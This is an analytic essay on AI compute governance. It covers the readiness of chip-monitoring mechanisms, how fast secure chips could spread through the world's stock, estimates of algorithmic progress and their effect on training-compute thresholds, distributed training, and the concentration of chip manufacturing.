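In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a simplified version of the nine technology readiness levels that engineers use to describe a technology's maturity. He calls a mechanism "currently deployable" if working prototypes or products exist (levels 7 to 9), "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research (levels 4 to 6), "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype (levels 2 and 3), and "speculative" if it is only a concept. Where his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious rating. His ratings for five ways of monitoring computation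 are typical of his ratings overall.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Software that recognises training from its use of power, network and memory | Currently deployable with honest customers; near-term against evasive ones |
| Checks on the identity of cloud customers | Near-term |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Currently deployable for finding large sites; near-term for recognising AI work |
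| Counting operations inside the chip | Requires R&D |

Much remains untested even for the mechanisms with high ratings. Software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published figures for how often power monitoring would misclassify other work, such as a climate simulation, as a training run.

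Counting operations inside the chip matters most for a limit on training, and Ansari compares three designs. The first would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to switch off an essential function when an authorised allowance runs out. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use at most about 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100, but all of them would be physically exposed. The second, flexHEG, concentrates protection in one enclosure, which is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure. The third and cheapest would reuse the H100's existing counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. Ansari considers it the weakest because engineers added those counters for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can reach them. He would use the existing counters where cloud companies cooperate and keep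 flexHEG's enclosed processor for more demanding purposes.

A mechanism can stay at readiness level 3 for 20 years if nobody pays to develop it, so readiness levels can't be converted directly into dates. For the least mature mechanisms, Ansari takes his estimates in years from CNAS, which gives 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough chips include them, or five and a half to eight years in total.

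### How much rests on one source

Ansari attributes both numbers to CNAS, though CNAS's summary of its report gives only the development time. Scher and Thiergart reviewed the literature and spoke to experts, but they too cite the CNAS report for tamper-evident chips and timed location checks. Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the flexHEG report, was also one of the CNAS report's three authors, according to *Secure, Governable Chips*, an announcement by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which collaborated on the CNAS report.

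The agreement among these publications that secure chips are a few years away is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it comes from one judgement, made in January 2024, about devices that nobody had built. The retrofit estimate is more independent, since Scher and Thiergart give their own reasons for it, but it is also a forecast about an unbuilt device.

If leading firms had started work when CNAS published its report, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028 by its estimate. In April 2026, Ansari still judged on-chip metering to be short of a working prototype. This doesn't refute CNAS, which estimated how much work the firms would have to do and didn't predict that they would do it. For the same reason, January 2028 is not a forecast of when the work will be finished. If the firms start in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2028 and January 2031 by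 the same estimate. Adding Ansari's four years for installation, the regime would start working between mid-2032 and January 2035.

### How fast a new mechanism spreads

Four years of installation may be too many or too few, depending on how fast the stock grows. The example of the metered chips assumed that it doubles every year. More generally, if the stock is *S* when covered chips (those that carry the mechanism) start shipping, and it grows by a factor *g* a year, the uncovered share after *T* years, ignoring retirements, is

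*S* / (*S* × *g*^*T*) = *g*^−*T*.

Faster growth therefore shrinks the old chips' share of the stock more quickly. The last column below shows how long it takes to cover seven eighths of the stock, the standard used in that example.

| Yearly growth | Uncovered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Seven eighths covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80% | 64% | 41% | 9.3 years |
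| 1.65 | 61% | 37% | 13% | 4.2 years |
| 2.25 | 44% | 20% | 4% | 2.6 years |
| 2.6 | 38% | 15% | 2% | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 1% | 1.9 years |

The right row depends partly on whether one counts chips or computing power. The factors 1.65 and 2.25 both come from Dean (2025), *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. Dean expected manufacturers to increase their yearly output of AI chips, measured by silicon area, by a factor of 1.65 each year, and the computing power of each unit of area to grow by a factor of 1.35. The product is 2.23, close to the 2.25 he forecast for the growth of the world's total AI computing power. Using 1.65 for computing power overestimates the length of the transition by more than a year and a half at the seven-eighths standard. For the number of chips, 1.65 is roughly right if output keeps growing at that rate, because the stock eventually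 grows as fast as production.

The latest measurements are a little above Dean's forecast. *AI chips*, a data page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, shows that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown at a similar rate, 2.5-fold a year, since 2024. Growth was faster before. Sales rose about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

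At the current rate, new chips would make up more than half of computing power after about nine months, 62% after one year, 85% after two and 98% after four. This explains most of the apparent disagreement between Ansari, who estimates four years for near-complete coverage, and Scher and Thiergart, who write that new chips need "over a year" to become a large fraction of the stock.

The growth rate could fall before any such chip ships. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, projects that annual growth will fall to a factor of 1.25 by 2031, mainly because the supply of lithography machines can't keep up. If secure chips arrived that year and growth then stayed at 1.25, two fifths of computing power in 2035 would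 still come from older, uncovered chips, unless owners had retired them by then.

### The chips that stay uncovered

The old chips keep all their computing power, however small their share of the total becomes. The amount of uncovered computing power therefore depends on when covered chips start shipping, and each year of delay multiplies it by *g*.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing power at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips. If that stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the amount of computing power not covered by the mechanisms would depend on when covered chips began shipping, as follows.

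| Covered chips start shipping | Uncovered computing power |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million H100-equivalents |
| July 2027 | 63 million |
| January 2030 | 685 million |

The second and third rows are 18 months and four years after the first, the two ends of CNAS's range. The uncovered stock grows elevenfold from the second row to the third. If growth slows, the last figure will be much smaller, but at Dean's growth factor of 2.25 it would still be about 380 million.

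With 63 million H100-equivalents outside the regime, a government could get the power of 100,000 H100s, enough for a frontier training run, by hiding only about one in 630 of them. The share is still a reasonable measure for a domestic reporting rule, because the leading developers buy the newest chips, and for smuggling, because the newest chips are the ones most worth smuggling. A verified treaty or a halt depends on the absolute number of chips outside the regime. Slower growth in chip production would therefore help a treaty or a halt by leaving fewer chips to find, even though the percentages would look worse.

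Epoch AI estimates that a typical chip probably lasts three to six years before it wears out or becomes uneconomic. But most chips in a fast-growing stock are young, so retirements come late. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total even if chips lasted forever. If shipments grow by a factor of 2.6 each year, that share is 85%.

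Suppose that every chip lasts exactly five years and that sales have been growing at that factor for some time. Two years after covered chips start shipping, 95% of the uncovered computing power would still be running. After four years, when Ansari's installation period would end, 62% would still be running, and all of that would be retired during the fifth year.

These lifespans also apply to owners who want to make money. A company replaces a working chip when a newer one does more computation for the same electricity and floor space. A government that wanted a secret cluster would accept the extra cost and keep the old chips for as long as they worked.

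### Updating, retrofitting or replacing old chips

A firmware update is the quickest way to reach chips already in use, but the owner has to install it. In CNAS's proposed design, and in the flexHEG, a chip stops working if it misses its updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest an update about every three months. Chips sold without such a lock will keep running on old firmware. Updates therefore suit cloud companies that intend to obey a reporting rule, and new exports if the seller installs the lock before shipping. They do very little about a state that has hidden its chips.

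Retrofitting gives stronger protection but requires physical access to every machine. Scher and Thiergart point out that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. To find them, inspectors would have to rely on owners' declarations, intelligence and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Ansari also says no one has published an answer to how much a retrofit would slow an AI chip if all the chip's data had to pass through a second processor.

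A retrofit design may be most useful on new chips. Scher and Thiergart note that technicians could fit the device after a chip leaves the factory and before it reaches a data centre. Covered chips could then start shipping after one or two years of development, perhaps two years earlier than with a redesigned chip. If computing power keeps growing at its current rate, starting two years earlier would leave inspectors about a seventh as much uncovered computing power to find.

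Replacing every chip would be the most thorough option. Computing power that grows 2.6-fold a year doubles in about nine months, so factories could replace all of the existing stock in that time if every new chip replaced an old one. Owners would lose their old chips and nine months of growth. Dean forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026, so replacement would cost hundreds of billions of dollars even if owners kept their buildings and power supplies.

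A cheaper alternative is to leave the old chips unmodified and move them to a small number of data centres, where cameras and inspectors would make sure that none left. Companies would still own the chips. Scher and Thiergart favour this approach and want preparations to begin early. It would cover declared chips much sooner than waiting for them to wear out, and it would work with any of the devices described above or with none. Like retrofitting, it would not cover chips that haven't been found.

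The figures for the main routes, counted from the start of serious work, are as follows.

| Route | Development | Installation | Total | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and a chip registry | Little or none | Under 1 year | Under 1 year | Governments must admit inspectors |
| Firmware updates | Months at best | Short if owners cooperate | Months at best | Weak against an owner who resists |
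| Retrofitted secure processor, for location checks | 1–2 years | About 1 year | 2–3 years | Inspectors must find the chips |
| New chips, seven eighths of computing power | 1.5–4 years | 2.2 years | 3.7–6.2 years | Old chips keep running |
| New chips, Ansari's four-year installation | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years | Some old chips may still be running |

The totals don't include time to pass laws, negotiate treaties, or redo a failed design. They also cover mechanisms that do different things, so a location check that works in three years would not replace a limit on training that takes seven.

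### What could shorten the times, and what has lengthened them

CNAS's range assumes that chipmakers are willing to cooperate. To encourage them, CNAS proposed that the US Commerce Department promise them access to export markets if they built in the security features. The government would spend nothing, and firms would regain sales lost to export controls. Buyers might also benefit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location checks would make compliance easier by letting chip owners show that their chips hadn't gone to forbidden users.

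Petrie and colleagues expected demand for secure hardware to come from AI companies and from export rules. AI companies want to protect their models from theft, which has already led chipmakers to offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and lets a machine prove what software it is running. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required strict security from 2026 in some foreign data centres that ran controlled models. In May 2025, a month after the flexHEG report appeared, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework. Commercial demand remains, but a treaty would require hardware that is secure against the company using it, and fear of theft gives a company no reason to pay for that.

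Missing standards are another obstacle. Petrie and colleagues write that no existing standard for tamper protection suits AI chips, so a government that wanted to require or buy such protection would have no standard to cite. Writing one would cost little compared with developing a chip.

Public money could start the work without waiting for demand. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has called for verification research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and at the National Science Foundation, as well as a fully verifiable data centre. Building one would replace some of the guesses in this literature with measurements, such as how much the checks slow down ordinary work. CNAS suggested a cheaper start, a public prize for anyone who finds a security flaw in today's AI chips.

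Money speeds up development most where engineers can try several designs at once, and less where steps have to follow one another. For example, a team must build a device before anyone can attack it, and must learn how the attack worked before building a better one. Scher and Thiergart list flexHEGs among the mechanisms whose development has to start early.

Governments can also have the mechanisms installed early. CNAS points out that a security module doesn't have to be used as soon as it is in the chips. If a government required the module now and decided later what rules it should enforce, the stock of chips without it would shrink in the meantime. A new rule might then need only a firmware update, cutting its lead time from years to months. Objections to surveillance and premature mandates still apply while the module is idle, because a later government could switch it on.

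AI may speed up the engineering. Petrie and colleagues hope it will reduce the cost of adapting verification protocols as AI technology changes. They imagine AI systems writing the software for checking complex claims, while other AI systems, given at least as much computing power, look for mistakes in it. Software would probably benefit most. Factories would still have to make the devices, technicians would have to install them, and foreign experts would want to take some of them apart.

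Attackers would have the same help in looking for flaws, and Scher and Thiergart count the new threats from highly capable AI among the main difficulties of verification. Installation would also still take 2.2 years, so if AI halved the development time for new chips, covering seven eighths of the world's computing power would take about three to four years instead of 3.7 to 6.2. AI good enough to do that would also be closer to the capabilities that the regime is supposed to govern, which would leave less time to put the regime in place and offset some of the time saved on the chips.

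## Measured trends in how much computing power a dangerous model needs

A treaty or a halt has to account for every cluster that could train a dangerous model, so the time left to put one in place depends on how large such a cluster must be. Nobody can measure that size directly, because people don't agree on which model would count as dangerous. As a proxy, researchers measure how fast the computation needed to reach a given test score falls as methods improve. They estimate that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over a long extrapolation, the lowest and highest estimates give deadlines seven years apart.

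### How researchers measure the fall

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ operations to train a model that answers 60% of the questions in a test, and a year later another developer gets the same score with 2 × 10²⁴. Training to that score has become five times as efficient. The gain may come from a better network design, a better training procedure or better data. Most researchers call all of this algorithmic progress. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence, Anson Ho prefers "software progress", because better data may account for most of the gain.

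One way to get a yearly rate is to repeat this comparison at many scores. For each score, the researcher finds the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, plots their computation over time and measures the slope. This method takes few assumptions, but each line is based on only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change its slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from these two models alone would give a fivefold gain in a month, or 244 million-fold in a year.

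The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once. In its simplest form,

capability = *k* × ln(training operations) + *b*,

where *k* says how much capability rises with computation and *b* stands for the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation behind an unchanged capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b* / *k*). The result is very sensitive to *k*, which is hard to estimate.

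Measured progress also depends on the target chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an early study in which Hernandez and Brown found that developers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, with 44 times less computation, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Progress looks small with an easier target, because early models need only a little more computation to reach it, but early models might never reach a harder target, so better methods seem to explain almost all of the improvement.

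### Three, six or sixty times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the oldest of the three main estimates, covers models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which is close to a 3-fold fall each year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later stages, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. Ho, who co-wrote the paper, now gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the yearly fall. He also concedes an objection from another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that the study assumed all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. Without that assumption, the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

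*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability, so that models could be compared even if they had never taken the same test. Estimating *k* required models that differ in computation but share the same methods and data. Only three such families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168 and *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives progress of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6-fold a year. Llama 2 alone would have given 4-fold, and Llama 3.1 alone 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

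The same month, Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) instead estimated how fast the computation needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. He fitted trend lines to the record-holders among models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index that averages ten tests. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year for the median capability level, and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average with weights he chose himself. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. For the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

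| What the estimate measures | Models from | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for a given accuracy at predicting text, pre-training only | 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Computation for a given capability across 38 tests, without distilled models | Mostly recent years | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Computation for matching an existing score, median level | 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 across levels |
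| The same, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 60-fold | as above |

The first and last rows therefore differ partly because they measure different things. Catching up is easier than going first because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, can often read how others reached it, and can use the existing model to write training data. The second estimate excludes distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, but Scher includes them, reasoning that followers will use whatever models exist.

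Some of the gap is probably error. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, which makes newer models look better than they are. He also suspected that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had made some of the trend lines start too high. Scher removed both and got 44-fold and 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that point. The two then made similar forecasts. In September 2025, a DeepSeek model had reached a score of 65 with 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher expected 1.9 × 10²³ to be enough a year later, a 20-fold reduction, and his critic expected 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold reduction. The forecasts came due on 29 September 2026, but checking them requires a reliable estimate of the computation used to train whichever model now holds the record.

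Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. He co-wrote two of the studies above, so his estimate isn't independent of them. The older consensus also carries little weight. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three figures of about 3-fold to 4-fold, but one concerns pre-training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of running models. Since these are different quantities, their agreement could be a coincidence.

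### From a yearly rate to a deadline

Let *C*₀ be the number of operations with which somebody could first train a dangerous model, and *C*₁ the number below which a regime no longer notices or no longer applies. If the requirement falls by a factor *a* each year, it stands at *C*₀ / *a*^*t* after *t* years. Setting this equal to *C*₁ gives

*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *C*₁) / ln(*a*).

The table starts from 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest training runs of 2025, and shows how many years pass before a smaller amount is enough.

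| The requirement falls to | Factor | 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 16-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶, the threshold in Executive Order 14110 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act | 50 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 × 10²⁴, about 500 H100s for a year | 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10²², about one H100 for a year | 50,000 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 10²¹, about one consumer chip for a year | 500,000 | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

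Converting operations into numbers of chips gives only rough figures. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and developers usually get about a third of that, or about 10²² operations a year. The figure for consumer chips can be checked against a recent experiment. *Agora* (2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 500 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which comes to 2.6 × 10²² operations. Some 330 machines, most of them with consumer chips, trained the model in 40 days, using at most 36 machine-years. Each machine therefore worked at a rate of about 7 × 10²⁰ operations a year, and a chip that didn't have to wait for data sent over the internet would have performed about 10²¹.

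Barnett thinks governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible at the last row. A halt becomes difficult long before that, around the third row. If the 2,400 chips that the smuggler moved through Malaysia were H100s, they could perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations in two and a half months. After a 100-fold fall in the computing power required, a government training a frontier model in secret would have to hide only one in 63,000 of the world's uncovered chips, instead of one in 630.

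If the first dangerous model takes more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations, every tenfold increase adds 2.1 years to the times in the table at 3-fold progress, 1.3 years at 6-fold and about half a year at 60-fold. The times are counted from when somebody could first train such a model, which may be years away or may already have happened. They also leave out improvements in chips. If each unit of silicon gets 1.35 times as fast every year, as Dean forecasts, the number of chips needed for a given capability falls 100-fold in 2.2 years at 6-fold progress, instead of 2.6.

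Which column applies also depends on the regime. If the leading developers keep training and only have to report it, followers can learn from their models, so the catch-up rates of 16-fold and 60-fold apply. Under an effective halt, someone trying to reach a new capability with a small cluster would have no better model to copy, so the 3-fold and 6-fold columns are the more natural guide. This gives Barnett some support, since a halt is the regime that depends most on the rate being slow.

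### Why the lower rows deserve less trust

Nobody has observed the computing power needed for a single capability fall 50,000-fold. MIRI's data cover no capability level for more than two and a half years, and cover most for less than one. Ho extrapolates over a longer period and doesn't believe the result. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look that different. Better data could explain some of the million-fold gain, but he isn't sure it explains enough.

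A second explanation, more important for governance, is that much of what looked like many separate inventions may have been a few whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Ho reports that it was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the curves to 10²³ operations and including later refinements gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the move to the Transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data.

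If that is right, small runs benefit less from new methods than large runs do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that cuts the computing needed by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵ operations but only by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵. The formula applies the same yearly reduction at every scale, so it would date the last two rows of the table too early.

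But the evidence for this is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the 20,000-fold figure depends on extending the curves another five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

A halt might also slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken it. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, computation budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and this growth may have driven measured progress more than the passage of time did. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model that assumes researchers discover better methods by running experiments on chips. In that model, if computation grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows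 half as fast. The assumption is contestable, as the paper acknowledges, because it rules out the possibility that AI could improve rapidly through better software alone.

That possibility is the main reason the requirement could fall faster than the table shows. If AI systems took over AI research, each generation could make the next one better at it. Ho leans towards thinking this won't lead to an explosion in progress, because he expects a shortage of computing power to hold it back. He still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at roughly 15%. That much progress would cut the requirement from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²¹ operations, below every row of the table except the last.

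### Distillation, and paying at the time of use

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% of the computation, not counting the computation used to train BERT itself. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ operations, distillation lets others reach the resulting capability with less computation, but it doesn't let anyone exceed it.

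Even without a law, leading developers can slow down those behind them by limiting who uses their best models. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off access to Claude for employees of OpenAI. Such limits work against some kinds of copying, but when a company sells public access to a model, others can still train their own models on its answers.

Inference scaling weakens training thresholds in a different way. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to Ho's review, early ones improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with a 10-fold increase in training computation. GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to an entry in *AI software progress*, a list of Epoch AI's research. On the scale of Ho and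 colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, so a regulator who ranked the two by training operations would have put them in the wrong order.

Higher running costs offset part of the saving in training computation. Scher compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training computation and performed better, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. Scher doubts that the extra cost matters much for catastrophic misuse and cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic thinks cost does matter for the tasks that businesses currently pay for.

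In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of using AI was falling 13-fold a year. Prices also reflect competition and cheaper chips, so this isn't an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, but it does mean that more people can afford long reasoning. Running thousands of copies at once, each reasoning at length, remains expensive.

Open models have followed the leaders closely. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, within months and with less training computation. Ho finds this unsurprising if software improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek used distillation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, once compressed, can run on a well-equipped home computer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. These few cases don't establish an average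 delay, but the first two models trailed the leaders by well under a year. A rule about training provides little protection beyond that delay.

### Training across many sites

Every row of the table is based on the assumption that the operations take place where a regulator could observe them. Distributed training weakens that assumption, but the two forms that Kryś and colleagues describe weaken it to very different degrees.

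Large companies would link several of their own data centres mostly because they are short of power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a training run that draws 10 gigawatts from a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but predicts that companies will build sites of several gigawatts before resorting to this. Each of the dozen sites would still be among the largest data centres in the world, so a regime based on counting large data centres would have more of them to count but would not otherwise need to change.

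The usual technique, DiLoCo, lets each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes, whereas conventional training combines them at every step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, removes the remaining need for the groups to wait for one another. A central program merges updates from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. The aim was reliability, because a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds if each chip fails once a year on average. In simulations of such a cluster, a single conventional run spent 40% of its time on useful work even when it could continue with fewer chips, while a run split into 16 groups spent 86%. The experiments on real chips used about a thousand of them, and model quality held up. The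 method makes very large training runs easier for companies that already own very large clusters, but does little for anybody who lacks the chips.

Bandwidth limits volunteers who pool machines over the internet. At a typical home upload speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 by the conventional method would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The DiLoCo training method can cut the traffic by a factor of 500 with a small loss of quality, and compression cuts it further. The loss grows with the number of groups of machines. Going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computation, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 groups gives a sixfold penalty. Epoch AI still concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, and that finding enough chips is the harder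 part.

At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the computation used for frontier models. The computation used in internet-trained runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet-trained runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the number used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a frontier cluster, but its members join because they are paid.

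Two results from 2026 fit the trend without changing it. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that anyone could help train, and claims a substantially larger scale than any earlier run of this kind. Its test scores approach those of conventionally trained models of similar size, though the comparisons aren't fully controlled. The Pluralis run was smaller, at about 1/19,000 of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but most of its machines had consumer chips. *Agora* makes this possible by splitting the model among the machines, so that none has to hold all of it. Because the machines were linked by ordinary internet connections, the network did only 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster of H100s.

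To undermine a halt, however, a volunteer network would only need to train one particular dangerous model, which is easier than catching up with a moving frontier. Suppose again that this takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today and that the largest network can supply 6 × 10²³, a gap of about 830-fold. If the network stopped growing, better methods alone would close the gap in 6.1 years at 3-fold progress a year, or 3.8 years at 6-fold. If the network also kept growing 20-fold a year, the gap would close in 1.6 or 1.4 years. These last two estimates are probably too short, because 20-fold growth gets harder as networks outgrow the supply of willing volunteers, and because savings found on giant clusters may not carry over to volunteer networks. Even so, distributed training and algorithmic progress are a much greater threat together than either looks alone.

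### Fixed thresholds and the developers who get there first

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold that legislators set in advance will probably miss dangerous models. Two later models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, illustrate her point.

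Ansari also criticizes the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, a threshold that at first covers only the leading models soon covers many others. Some experts want to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The Act allows revisions but contains no formula for them. Like Executive Order 14110, it relies on developers to report their own figures.

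A fixed threshold comes to cover unremarkable models and miss capable ones. Suppose a legislature sets it at the size of today's largest run. With frontier runs growing 5-fold a year, the largest run two years later would be 25 times the threshold, and many unremarkable models would exceed it. If the computation needed for a given capability also falls 6-fold a year, a model as capable as today's best would by then need 36 times less computation and fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt the unremarkable models, but also more models as capable as today's best.

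Which problem matters depends on the kind of rule. A reporting duty is meant to show the government what the most advanced developers are doing, so its threshold should rise with the frontier, and a rule could define it as a fraction of the largest known training run. A halt has to keep everyone below a certain capability, so its threshold must fall. Hooker's criticism is serious for reporting duties, but letting an agency change the threshold is a fairly easy remedy. For a halt, changing the threshold gains only a little time.

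Defenders of compute governance reply with Heim and colleagues' argument from relative capability, and figures from Ho and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the gap between developers. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. A developer with fixed computing power would improve by about 0.3 units a year through better methods alone, so it would fall behind by about another 0.25 units each year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o1 and its successor, o3. The 0.3 estimate is uncertain, and at the top of its range, 0.5, the gap would hardly widen.

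If the developers with the most chips reach each capability first, governing them gives governments time to prepare, even as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. The third row of the table shows that a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computation matches a new capability after 1.7 years if progress is 16-fold a year, and after 1.1 years if it is 60-fold. In that time, a government that had tested the leader's model could warn hospitals and power companies, have software makers repair the flaws that the model can exploit, or tighten the rules for everybody else. A year is long enough to repair a good deal of software, but it is short for building up stocks of vaccines and shorter than nearly every estimate of how long it takes to get new security hardware into most of the world's chips.

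The reply also requires the leader to tell the government what it has built, including models it uses only internally, and to keep the weights secure, since a theft or an open release would eliminate the interval. The reply doesn't help the case for a halt, because a halt fails as soon as the first developer builds a dangerous model. Supporters of a halt have to rely instead on the columns of the table that show slower trends, and on the hope that progress in methods slows down once nobody can run large experiments.

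## Data on who makes AI chips and where the chips are

A government can put a mechanism into new AI chips only if the companies that make them must obey that government or another that agrees with it. This is still true of the companies that make nearly all AI chips, measured by computing power. Whether it will be true in five or ten years depends mostly on China, which is building its own chip industry to stop relying on foreign suppliers.

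### How concentration becomes leverage

The main parts of an AI chip are the logic, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the logic that supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. American companies design most AI chips. TSMC makes most of the logic and depends on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to do so. Ansari names Samsung and Intel as the only other leading-edge chipmakers in 2023. Nvidia's memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

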